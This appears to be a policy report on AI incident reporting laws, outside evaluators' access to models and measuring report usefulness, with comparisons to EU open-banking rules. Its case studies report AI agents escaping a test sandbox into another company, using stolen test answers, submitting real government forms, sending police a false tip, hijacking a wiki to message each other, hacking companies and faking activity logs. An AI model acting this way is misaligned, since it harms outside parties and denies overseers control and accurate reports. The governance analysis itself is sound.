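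| Content | Four items | The office can add items by rule | Nine items, seven of them in the first report | Preserved evidence and an analysis of the cause |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Confidential | Confidential, with some sharing between authorities | Encourages public sharing |
| Follow-up | Developer may amend its report | The office can require more by rule | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Stronger controls before the agents resume work |

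The Code sets the EU's deadlines, which act legal lists in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. Providers get longer to report a death than a breach, presumably because a breach can spread during the investigation and it may take time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

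The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause and any pattern of related near misses can come later. If the company doesn't yet know something, it notes that in the report and files anyway.

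act legal noticed that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official with three reports on one event would have to work out which was the latest. The Code also lets a provider group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could therefore have counted as one report, had they been reportable at all.

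### Four real cases

When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the definition and show why. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, and it has further conditions:

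- **Deception.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. It is unclear whether they hid this from OpenAI or simply used every means they could find.
- **No test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, but it hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. The incident arguably meets this condition.
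- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to show, because nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited.

All three must hold at once, which makes the category narrower than it looks. Suppose a lawyer put the chances at 50%, 80% and 20% and treated them as independent. The incident would then have only an 8% chance of qualifying. (The percentages are invented.)

Arnold and Llerena also object that the test is circular. An official would need a report to find out whether a model has deceived anyone or become more dangerous, but the developer has to send one only if the model has done so. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same problem when they take effect in January.

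OpenAI did notify the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, and the list quoted by DLA Piper (2025) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. The Commission has said in guidelines that such breaches count, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidelines aren't binding.

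A second dispute concerns testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty because of this exemption. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view of this incident but warns that future ones may escape the duty. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The exemption is also harder to rely on here because OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved.

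The visa applications are a simpler case. Hoefer explains that Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the live form and submitted that instead. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the model was deceiving Anthropic, so the state definitions almost certainly don't apply, and the EU's probably doesn't either. The State Department said nobody had compromised its systems, so even the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches is a poor fit.

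The federal guidance covers this case better. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set. Its examples include unauthorised communications with outside parties. A company would still have wide discretion to decide that 20 unprocessed forms aren't "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work.

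The false homicide tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police probably gets the same results. But if officers had acted on it and injured an innocent person, the event might have counted as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, which California requires developers to report, even though the model's behaviour would have been identical. It is reasonable for compensation to depend on luck, since an unharmed person has little to claim for, but luck is a poor way to decide which failures a regulator learns about.

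In a fourth case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in spring 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI later filed an EU incident report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it isn't clear which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, because nobody had shown any measurable harm.

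| Case | State definitions | EU | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California officials | Reported; duty disputed | Control incident |
| Visa applications | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| False police tip | Not unless someone was injured | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| German wiki | Unclear; depends on whether the agents were evading monitoring | Reported; duty unclear | Control incident |

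The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January, and the three agencies published their guidance only after these events, so the table treats every definition as if it had already applied. Only the definition in the non-binding document fits all four events.

### Late reports and late detection

Anthropic's model filed its first visa application in May. The company found out in late September, about four months later, and told the State Department on 8 October. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, the department would have heard at most two weeks sooner. The false police tip also went undetected for about two months, and the police didn't hear about it until early October.

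A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't make a company discover incidents sooner. It could even make matters worse, since the deadline never begins for a company that doesn't look for incidents. But if lawmakers counted from the incident instead, a developer that discovered it after the deadline would already be in breach and would have a reason to keep quiet.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. OpenAI learned of it only after Hugging Face went public on 16 July, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Outside researchers found the wiki. In both cases, a company with highly skilled engineers didn't notice what its own agents were doing.

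Deadlines do help when a company knows about an incident but delays reporting it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

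A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address OpenAI's reason for waiting. The first notice can be very short if the law also requires the fuller report. Arnold and Llerena suggest this two-step approach for cases where a full report would distract engineers from containing the problem. Apollo Research (2025) proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security.

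Addressing late detection requires a separate duty to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU Code must check media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of problems, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. The federal guidance recommends a similar reporting channel and that developers test whether their monitoring works.

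Channels for receiving incident reports help only if victims know whom to contact. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used. It might have waited much longer for an explanation if OpenAI had not recognised its own agents in the public account of the attack.

Regulators could also ask for a written explanation whenever more than, say, 30 days pass between an incident and its discovery. This wouldn't help detect incidents, but companies would have to account for slow detection as well as slow reporting. The requirement would have applied to both the visa applications and the police tip.

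### The people affected

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state but not to the victims, whereas the federal guidance puts coordination with affected parties ahead of notifying the government. In a Philadelphia murder case involving a false tip, detectives could have dropped the lead if they had been told, but a state emergency office could have done very little.

Victims and regulators also need different information. If an AI agent enters a company's systems, the company needs to know what the agent reached and when, so that it can change passwords and check for damage. A regulator might most want an analysis of how the developer trained the model, which is of little use to the company.

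The victim may have its own legal deadlines. European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to notify its regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, and HSF Kramer notes that this applies whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. If the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion, the 72 hours may start only when the developer tells it, so any delay by the developer could also mean that the victim's customers find out later.

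Governments also have to be ready to receive reports. OpenAI was at fault for using a public inbox, but governments could make this mistake less likely by publishing a single address for AI incident reports and having staff check it every day. Emil Michael's planned federal reporting system could provide such an address in the United States.

The authority needs the power to ask questions after it receives a report. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission revealed in October 2026 that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about the summer's incidents, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A Commission spokesperson, speaking about the wiki report, said such reports are "not just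 a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

SB 53 has much weaker follow-up. A developer could meet its reporting duty with four short answers and send nothing more. Arnold and Llerena list questions that those answers would leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether there had been earlier warning signs and what would change before testing resumed. They argue that authorities need investigative powers because nobody can predict every useful question before a serious event.

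### Seven proposed changes

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations for incident reporting laws:

1. Require reports on near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.
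5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Run trials of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face, visa and police incidents all happened during tests, so a law that applied only from a model's release would miss them. SB 53 doesn't generally exclude testing, and the main obstacle to reporting these incidents under it is the harm threshold. The EU, however, should clarify its exemption for testing.

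The case for preserving data is also strong. In a letter to Anthropic about a separate set of breakouts, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar asked whether the company had collected network logs from its test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. It also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity earlier, a question from August that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed. No later investigation can answer that question properly if the logs no longer exist. The EU Code requires companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years.

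Checking the repairs matters because companies announce them freely. Anthropic has restricted some of its models' internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). These changes sound sensible, but if no law covers the incidents, no regulator has a clear duty to check whether the changes work.

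Near misses, independent investigations and safe harbours are harder questions.

### Near misses

The federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, an agent in a closed test might get past the first barrier while trying to reach the internet, but be stopped by a second before anything happens outside the company.

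Hoefer argues that a collection of near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows only what failed once. Near misses also come sooner. If ten developers had reported in spring 2026 that agents were getting past the same kind of barrier, OpenAI might have changed its test environment before July. This is speculation, but aviation safety reporting depends on the same reasoning.

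The main objection is that developers would have to file too many reports. Heron, the fictional model from the documentation example, escaped from its test environment in 12 of 400 attempts. If nobody told it to escape, each escape could count as a control incident or a near miss, depending on how far it got. A developer that ran the test every week would then file more than 600 reports a year on one model, mostly about things the developer already knew.

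Reporting totals would solve most of this. In a quarterly report, the developer could state that Heron had escaped 12 times in 400 attempts, that an outer barrier had stopped it each time, and that nine of the escapes used the same leaked password. An official would learn more from that one entry than from 12 separate forms. Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports of this kind and would let companies combine and anonymise them.

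Another objection is that companies with better monitoring will find more near misses and look less safe. Publishing raw totals by company would punish the developers that monitored most closely. The regulator should probably keep company totals confidential and publish the patterns instead.

The boundaries of what counts as a near miss will also be vague, since almost any failure could foreseeably have led to something worse. That would be a serious problem if a missed report carried a $1 million fine. It matters much less for a quarterly summary, where a regulator can correct a company's interpretation in the next round. Near-miss reporting therefore seems worth requiring, but with light duties and small penalties at first.

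### Independent investigations

A company that investigates its own incident decides which questions to ask. OpenAI let METR, the non-profit evaluator, examine the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic agreed to work with METR on a review of its own breakouts. Both deserve some credit for this, but GovAI says the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. Neither California nor the EU requires an outside investigation.

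Compulsory investigations would be expensive and slow, and few people can do them well. An investigator may need access to unreleased models and logs that would help an attacker, so each investigation also creates a security risk. METR's use of free OpenAI credits shows how hard it is for investigators to stay financially independent of the company they are investigating.

Matias and Zhang warn that the way developers train some models gives those models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods to minimise this. An investigator who asks a model why it did something may get a plausible but false answer. Logs and repeated experiments provide more reliable evidence, but outsiders can get that evidence only with the developer's cooperation or a legal right to it.

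Only some incidents justify a full investigation. Investigating 20 unprocessed visa forms would probably be a waste, but an intrusion into another company's systems by a model nobody outside the developer can examine is a good candidate. A regulator could order two or three investigations a year, choose the investigators, set their questions, and recover the cost from large developers. The power to order investigations would also give companies a reason to answer the regulator's ordinary questions properly.

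### Safe harbours

Supporters of a safe harbour want to reduce the legal risk of candid reporting by protecting companies from some penalties or lawsuits if they report promptly and honestly. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, but they propose cheaper reporting infrastructure and rules on conflicts of interest rather than legal protection.

The EU offers weaker protection. The Commission says that filing a serious incident report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in the report. act legal is unsure whether even this limited principle will hold in practice.

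Most of the legal danger probably comes from lawsuits and regulators' fines. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted without instructions. Civil claims fit existing law more easily. HSF Kramer expects courts to be able to apply familiar questions about a company's duty of care, and disputes to centre on the record of which safeguards were in place and why.

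The conflict is real because a regulator needs that record in a good incident report. A broad safe harbour would encourage companies to write the record honestly, but could leave a victim unable to prove carelessness. A company might also run a reckless test and expect protection because it reported the result the next day.

Whether the protection justifies this drawback depends on how much companies would disclose without it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed incidents without a safe harbour, but nobody knows how many other incidents companies have kept to themselves.

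GovAI recommends a trial, which is a sensible response to this uncertainty. One version would stop regulators from using the report itself to impose a fine, but leave the underlying logs available to victims and courts. This protection wouldn't cover false or late reports, or failures the company already knew about and had ignored. If reports hadn't become more frequent or detailed within two years, lawmakers could let the protection expire.

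### Trying the rules before they bind

In 2023, Australia's standards body mistakenly made new reporting requirements for banks optional. A few banks would probably have caught the error if they had tried to fill in a draft return. Heidi Richards's review suggested that companies test drafts before they became final.

Testing AI incident rules would take much less work than testing banking software. A definition is a sentence or two, and a group of people can apply it to a dozen known cases in an afternoon.

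Suppose New York's office drafted this trigger: "Report any uninstructed action by a model that affects a person or system outside the developer." It would cover the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications, the police tip and the wiki. But it would also cover a harmless email that a customer's AI assistant sent to the wrong address, and a developer with millions of users might have thousands of those a week. It wouldn't cover Heron's escapes into an outer barrier, although they might be the most useful warning on the list.

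A second draft could require a notice within 72 hours when the action involved unauthorised access, a false statement to a public authority or a risk of physical harm. That would cover the breach and the police tip. Near misses and minor contacts with outsiders, including the email and Heron's escapes, would go into a quarterly summary.

This version less clearly covers the visa applications. A practice application presumably contains made-up answers, which become false statements when a model sends them to the real State Department. But the 20 applications were incomplete, and a company might argue that they stated too little to be false. The office could fix this by replacing "a false statement to" with "an unauthorised submission to".

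The word "uninstructed" also needs testing. Somebody did instruct Anthropic's model to submit a visa form, but not the real one. A company lawyer might call the submission instructed, while an official would almost certainly disagree. The office could ask a lawyer, an official, an engineer and an outside researcher to sort the same cases separately, then rewrite any wording they interpret differently.

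The form needs its own test. A developer could fill it in using only what it knew three days after discovering an incident, and an official could then try to decide from the answers whether to call the developer, warn a victim or wait. Any question whose answer the official didn't use could be moved to the later report.

Rules that fit past cases perfectly may fit the next incident badly. Most of the known cases involve agents on the internet during tests. The office should therefore add some invented cases, such as a model that quietly spoils its developer's safety research or an agent that makes a series of small unauthorised payments. The second draft's list of urgent actions probably covers neither.

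## Giving evaluators access that works

An evaluator can have access to an AI model and still be unable to test it properly. Suppose a developer gives an outside laboratory a login three days before a release, with the same request limit as any customer. The developer can truthfully say publicly that outsiders evaluated its model, although the laboratory had time for only a fraction of its tests.

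Open banking had the same problem. Banks built interfaces because the law required them to, but some were slow, unreliable or so awkward that customers gave up halfway through connecting an account.

### Parity with the bank's own service

*Obligations for a dedicated interface*, an article of PSD2's technical rules, requires a bank's interface for data recipients to match the availability, performance and support of the bank's own online service. The EU chose this comparison over a fixed standard, such as a one-second response time. A bank already has a good reason to maintain its own app, because it loses customers if the app keeps crashing. It has much less reason to maintain an interface that mainly helps its competitors.

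Banks must also set public targets for the interface that are at least as strict as those for their customers' service, and publish quarterly statistics on both. National authorities have to monitor the interfaces and stress-test them, but the article includes no instructions for doing so. The EBA has received a question about what the monitoring should cover and how authorities should conduct the tests.

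Parity is a poor standard if the bank's own service is bad. Ifrim, on the payments news site The Paypers, warns that parity could even make some interfaces worse, and argues for adding minimum benchmarks.

The EU also planned for failures of the bank's data interface. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), an outage can be presumed when five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. Data recipients may then connect through the bank's customer website until the interface recovers. This is safer than ordinary screen scraping because they must identify themselves to the bank, log the data they read and, if asked, justify their use of the website to the regulator.

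A bank could get an exemption from building the fallback if its interface met the parity rule, satisfied data recipients in testing and had been in wide use for at least three months, and if the bank fixed problems without undue delay. If performance or repairs fell short for more than two weeks, the authority had to withdraw the exemption, and the bank then had up to two months to build the fallback. Data recipients could therefore wait more than ten weeks for an emergency fallback.

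The 30-second test also detects only failures to respond. An interface that instantly returned the wrong balance would pass, and someone would have to show that the bank had broken the parity rule in another way.

### Obstacles on the customer's path

A fast interface is little use if customers never finish the consent process. The technical rules therefore ban obstacles such as extra registrations for data recipients and extra checks of the customer's consent.

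The EBA's June 2020 opinion applied this ban to banks' existing practices. It found that a bank created an obstacle if it made customers type their account number on its page. If customers could log in to the bank's app with a fingerprint, they had to be able to do the same when they arrived from another firm's app. Redirecting customers to the bank's website to log in was not an obstacle in itself, although the rules list forced redirection as a possible one.

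The EBA regarded the obstacles as breaches of the law, but the following year it still had to press national authorities to act. One reason may be that each extra step looks harmless on its own. If four unnecessary steps each deter 10% of the customers who reach them, about a third of customers never finish (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%).

### What Europe's new rules change

The EU plans to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will apply directly in every member state. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the text in May by 50 votes to 2. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 to 0.

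The PSR was not yet law on 2 November, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The full Parliament still had to vote on it, and the text then had to be signed and published. HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook* explains that the PSR will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks probably won't have to follow it before late 2028.

The table draws on HSF Kramer for the penalties and on Finologee, a software supplier to banks, for the other changes.

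| Subject | PSD2 and its technical rules | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Same performance as the customer's service | Also, response times no longer than the customer's |
| Signs of an outage | Five requests in a row without a reply within 30 seconds | Five requests in a row with a server error or no reply within 30 seconds |
| Fallback | The customer's interface, unless the bank has an exemption | No permanent fallback |
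| Obstacles | Four examples | Twelve examples |
| Penalties | Left to member states | Up to 3% of average daily turnover for each day of a breach, for at most six months |

The PSR also requires a month's notice of planned maintenance, which should normally happen between midnight and 6 a.m. The EBA will have nine months after the PSR enters into force to draft standards on how quickly banks must restore a failed interface.

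Removing the fallback is the riskiest change. The EBF (2024), a European banking lobby group, welcomed the move to APIs alone and opposed any new or permanent alternative. Banks will save money by maintaining one channel for data recipients instead of two. But PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) notes that the PSR also bans screen scraping outright, so a budgeting app will have no other way to get data when an interface fails. The new penalties and repair times will have to work much better than enforcement did under PSD2.

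### Conformance tests and end-to-end tests

Conformance tests check only an interface's replies, while an end-to-end test covers the whole service as a customer uses it. A tester with a real account starts in the budgeting app, gives consent, logs in at the bank and checks that the transactions in the app match those on the bank's website.

According to Heidi Richards's review for the Australian Treasury, companies thought the ACCC's conformance tests gave less assurance than end-to-end tests on live systems. But banks couldn't run end-to-end tests effectively unless they were also accredited to receive data. Data recipients blamed poor testing facilities for some of the faults they kept finding. Richards also heard that it was not unusual for only 50–60% of customers' consents to succeed. A bank could easily miss this problem if it tested only its replies.

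Data recipients also said quality was poor because banks hardly used the shared data themselves. One mid-sized bank had a single active consent. If a field was wrong, nobody at the bank would notice until an outside firm complained.

AI developers can avoid this by having their own safety testers use the same interface as outside evaluators. If the interface drops long test runs or cuts off answers, the developer's testers will lose their own results and have a reason to get it fixed.

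An end-to-end test for AI could also be simple. The developer runs 100 tasks on a model and records its score. The evaluator then runs the same tasks through the evaluation interface. If the developer's score is 62 and the evaluator's is 41, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the two sides should find the cause before the real evaluation starts. For example, the interface might be serving an older version of the model, even though every reply is correctly formatted.

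### Four levels of access

The permissions an evaluator needs depend on the question. Evaluation access comes in four broad levels:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The public model, with a customer's safeguards and limits | How the product behaves in normal use | What the model can do without those safeguards |
| Extended queries | Higher limits, unreleased versions, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning | What the model is capable of, and how much the safeguards reduce the risk | Tests the company ran but didn't disclose |
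| Internal information | Training details, logs, earlier test results, interviews with staff | Whether the company's account of the model is accurate | Behaviour nobody at the company tested for |
| The model itself | The weights (the numbers a model learns in training), usually on the developer's own computers | What happens inside the model as it answers, and how further training changes it | How the company uses the model, without internal information as well |

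Northfield, the fictional developer, has a model called Heron that escaped from a test environment in 12 of 400 attempts. An evaluator needs extended queries to check that figure before Heron's release, and needs Northfield's logs to find out whether it ran the test five times and reported only the best result. Access to the weights would be a less direct way to answer either question and would create a much bigger security risk.

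An evaluator may also need several levels of access at once. Someone who has the weights but doesn't know how the company trained the model could spend weeks working out something an engineer could have explained in five minutes.

### What the laws provide

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the strongest right of access. The Commission can use it when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request source code, so its access could cover all four levels. The Commission must state its reasons and set a deadline in each request, and it can fine a developer that doesn't provide access.

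However, only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this right, so an independent laboratory that wants to test a model still has to ask the developer. Article 92 also has no equivalent of the parity rule for banks. A developer could meet the deadline with an interface that was too slow for the planned tests, and the Commission would have to argue that this didn't count as access.

The Code of Practice is more specific about the conditions evaluators work under. Companies that sign it commit to using independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. It also lists what evaluators may need, such as access to a model's reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

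Illinois gives auditors access to internal information but no express right to query the model, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own framework without learning whether the company's tests were good. California and New York don't require developers to give outside evaluators any access.

### What evaluators received

Evaluators' accounts suggest that time, model versions and information all matter. METR said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort would have produced better performance. A rushed test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist.

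In May 2025, Anthropic published Apollo Research's findings on an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo had found so much deceptive behaviour that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem by the time it released the model. That may be true, but Apollo's findings can't confirm it because they came from the earlier version.

METR got more information for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's development. METR based part of its conclusion on those answers, though it couldn't check all of them independently. It disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

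These accounts are about developers that chose to admit evaluators and let them describe the limits. Companies that admit no evaluators generate no such complaints, so the public record probably makes access look better than it is across the industry.

### A sample service standard

A law or contract could address these problems with terms that both sides can measure. The numbers below are illustrative, except the 20 working days, which come from the Code.

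| Term | Standard |
|---|---|
| Onboarding | Working access within five working days of an accredited evaluator's request |
| Evaluation period | 20 working days, starting when an end-to-end trial succeeds |
| Model version | The version intended for release, with a fixed identifier; five extra days if the developer makes a substantial change |
| Query limit | At least 1 million tokens a minute |
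| Uptime | 99.5%, with at least 95% of test attempts free of interface faults |
| Support | An answer from an engineer within one working day |
| Parity | Access at least as good as that of the developer's own testers at the same level |
| Remedy | Extra time for every day lost, public disclosure of unresolved breaches and a daily penalty for serious ones |

**Query limit.** Suppose an evaluator wants to run ten tests on Heron, each with 400 attempts of up to 500,000 tokens. That could require 2 billion tokens. At a customer's limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the tests would take about 14 days of continuous use, and repeating them after finding a mistake would use up the roughly four-week evaluation period. At 1 million tokens a minute, the full set would take about 33 hours.

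A high uptime percentage can hide a serious fault. An interface that restarts for one minute a day is available 99.93% of the time, but if each restart ends every test in progress, about half of all 12-hour attempts will fail. The standard therefore also counts attempts that finish without an interface fault. Open banking's uptime figures don't have this problem because banking requests last only a second or two.

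**Model version.** Developers often keep improving a model until shortly before release, and a ban on changes during an evaluation would discourage them from fixing the problems the evaluator finds. If the model changes, extra days let the evaluator repeat the most important tests on the new version. Without a fixed identifier for each version, the evaluator might not know that the model had changed.

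**Parity.** Evaluators' access should be judged against that of the company's own safety testers, because customers' access may be far too limited. If those testers can use a browser tool or read the model's reasoning, an evaluator with the same level of access should be able to as well. As Ifrim argues about banking, fixed minimums matter because without them a company that neglects its own testers could offer outsiders equally bad conditions.

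A list of banned obstacles would also help. It could include making accredited evaluators reapply for every new model or sign a new contract each time a test needs another tool.

**Remedy.** Suppose Northfield provides working access to Heron three days late, makes a substantial change to the model halfway through, and has two days of outages. The evaluation period then starts three days late and lasts 27 working days instead of 20, so the evaluator finishes ten working days behind schedule.

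Extra time helps only if Northfield waits for the results. None of the three state laws makes a developer delay a release until outside evaluators finish, so a company could go ahead without them. If it does, its transparency report should have to state which tests were unfinished and which terms it broke. The prospect of embarrassment would influence some companies, and readers would know not to treat an incomplete evaluation as one that found no problems.

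For serious or repeated breaches, the PSR offers a model for a daily penalty, set at 3% of daily turnover. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover takes in about €27 million a day, so it would owe roughly €820,000 for each day of the breach. After two days, the total would exceed California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A company might still pay the penalty to beat a competitor by a week, but ignoring an evaluator for months would be expensive.

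Evaluators could abuse these rules by claiming that every inconvenience was a breach. A regulator should therefore settle disputes within a few days, using the interface's logs, and cap the total extension at perhaps another 20 working days.

Evaluators should also have a fallback. Data recipients could use the bank's website during an outage, but an evaluator testing an unreleased model has no public version to switch to. The best substitute is probably a room at the developer's office, where the evaluator can use the same computers as the company's staff.

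### Security, secrets and competence

Security is the strongest objection to wider access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and every additional person with access makes theft easier. Evaluators should therefore get the lowest level of access they need to answer their question, and work with weights only on the developer's secure computers.

But a company can also use security as an excuse to keep evaluators out. The PSR deals with a similar problem in banking. Finologee explains that banks may apply fraud controls to requests from data recipients if the controls are proportionate, justified case by case and equally strict for the bank's own comparable services. They may not block all outside firms to prevent fraud. An AI developer could likewise be required to show why a restriction was necessary and whether its own testers faced it too.

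A developer can't treat outside evaluators exactly as it treats employees, because it can vet, supervise and dismiss employees in ways it can't with outsiders. It could reasonably require a visiting evaluator to work under supervision even if its own engineers don't. It would have a much weaker case for refusing to let an evaluator with suitable security clearance see the model's test results.

Trade secrets mostly concern internal information and the model itself. A developer may fear that an evaluator will reveal its training methods to a competitor, perhaps by taking a job there. Confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival would reduce this risk, although a long waiting period could deter good evaluators.

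Protecting confidential information shouldn't give the developer control over the evaluator's conclusions. The developer could have ten working days to identify trade secrets or dangerous details in a draft report, and the evaluator could then remove them and mark each deletion. The regulator would receive the full version. OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5 went further. Even if a developer never uses such a right, readers can't tell whether it influenced the report.

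Developers also have reason to worry about incompetent evaluators. A badly designed test could raise a false alarm or, worse, create false confidence. It could also harm third parties. The Gemini model that hacked three companies did so during a test by an outside laboratory.

Accreditation is a good answer to much of this. Open banking already has registers of approved data recipients, and PSD2's technical rules treat any additional registration a bank demands as a possible obstacle. A similar register of AI evaluators could cover technical skill, security and financial independence, and developers would have to give anyone on it the appropriate level of access.

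The requirements for evaluators should rise with the level of access. Ordinary queries need no accreditation, since any customer can make them. Evaluators who want extended queries might first have to find known faults in a practice model and show that their test environment can contain an AI agent. Access to model weights would also require strict checks of staff and premises.

Accreditation could also worsen the shortage of evaluators. Australia opened its banking scheme with only two accredited recipients ready to receive data, and AI has a smaller pool of candidates. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Temporarily accrediting small teams under an experienced laboratory's supervision would let new evaluators build a record. An authority should also be able to suspend an evaluator that leaks information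 or repeatedly produces poor work, without requiring the developer to reconsider everyone else's access.

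## How to measure whether reports are useful

If a state opens a portal for AI incident reports and receives none for a year, there may have been no incidents, or the legal threshold may have been too high to cover the ones that happened. Developers may also have failed to notice reportable incidents, or noticed them and chosen not to report them.

A year without reports is reassuring only if officials already know that developers find and report most incidents. Suppose five reportable incidents happened that year. If developers have an 80% chance of reporting each one, the chance that officials receive no reports is about 0.03% (0.2⁵). If developers have only a 10% chance of reporting each one, it is about 59% (0.9⁵).

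A report is useful if it leads someone to make a different decision, or to make the same decision sooner. Receiving many reports therefore wouldn't prove that the scheme works. Filing rates, completeness and timeliness are easier to measure than usefulness, but a perfect report that is filed within a day and never opened is less useful than a late, incomplete email that prompts a victim to change its passwords. Filing rates still matter, because a report can't influence anyone if it is never filed.

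California's reporting portal may be nearly empty. Developers and members of the public can both file reports there confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. At a hearing in August 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (Mission Local).

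### Explaining an empty portal

Each explanation would leave different evidence outside the portal:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| No incidents | Outsiders search thoroughly and find none, and random checks of developers' logs find none |
| Threshold too high | Outsiders know of worrying events, but officials decide that they don't qualify |
| Poor detection | Developers learn of qualifying incidents from outsiders, or miss incidents that testers stage on purpose |
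| Concealment | Internal messages or employees' reports show that a developer knew |

If few reports arrive, the easiest explanation to check is that incidents are falling below the reporting threshold. Officials can list the incidents they have heard about from other sources and count how many would qualify. In California, the threshold already explains part of any lack of reports, since officials said that the Hugging Face hack fell below it.

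In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. If the legislature agrees, the number of reports will probably rise even if models behave as before. Officials could keep the trend comparable by also counting how many reports would have qualified under the old definition.

Poor detection is harder to rule out, because officials have to look for incidents that the company missed. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, had a similar problem and only one source of data, and partly solved the problem by checking records that its own system had not flagged.

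An auditor could do the same with a developer's test runs. Suppose the auditor checks 200 randomly chosen unflagged runs and finds no incidents. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by the sample size, a common rule of thumb), so a developer with 100,000 unflagged runs could have missed up to 1,500 incidents. The auditor also needs logs that the models can't edit. According to Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs before the Hugging Face hack.

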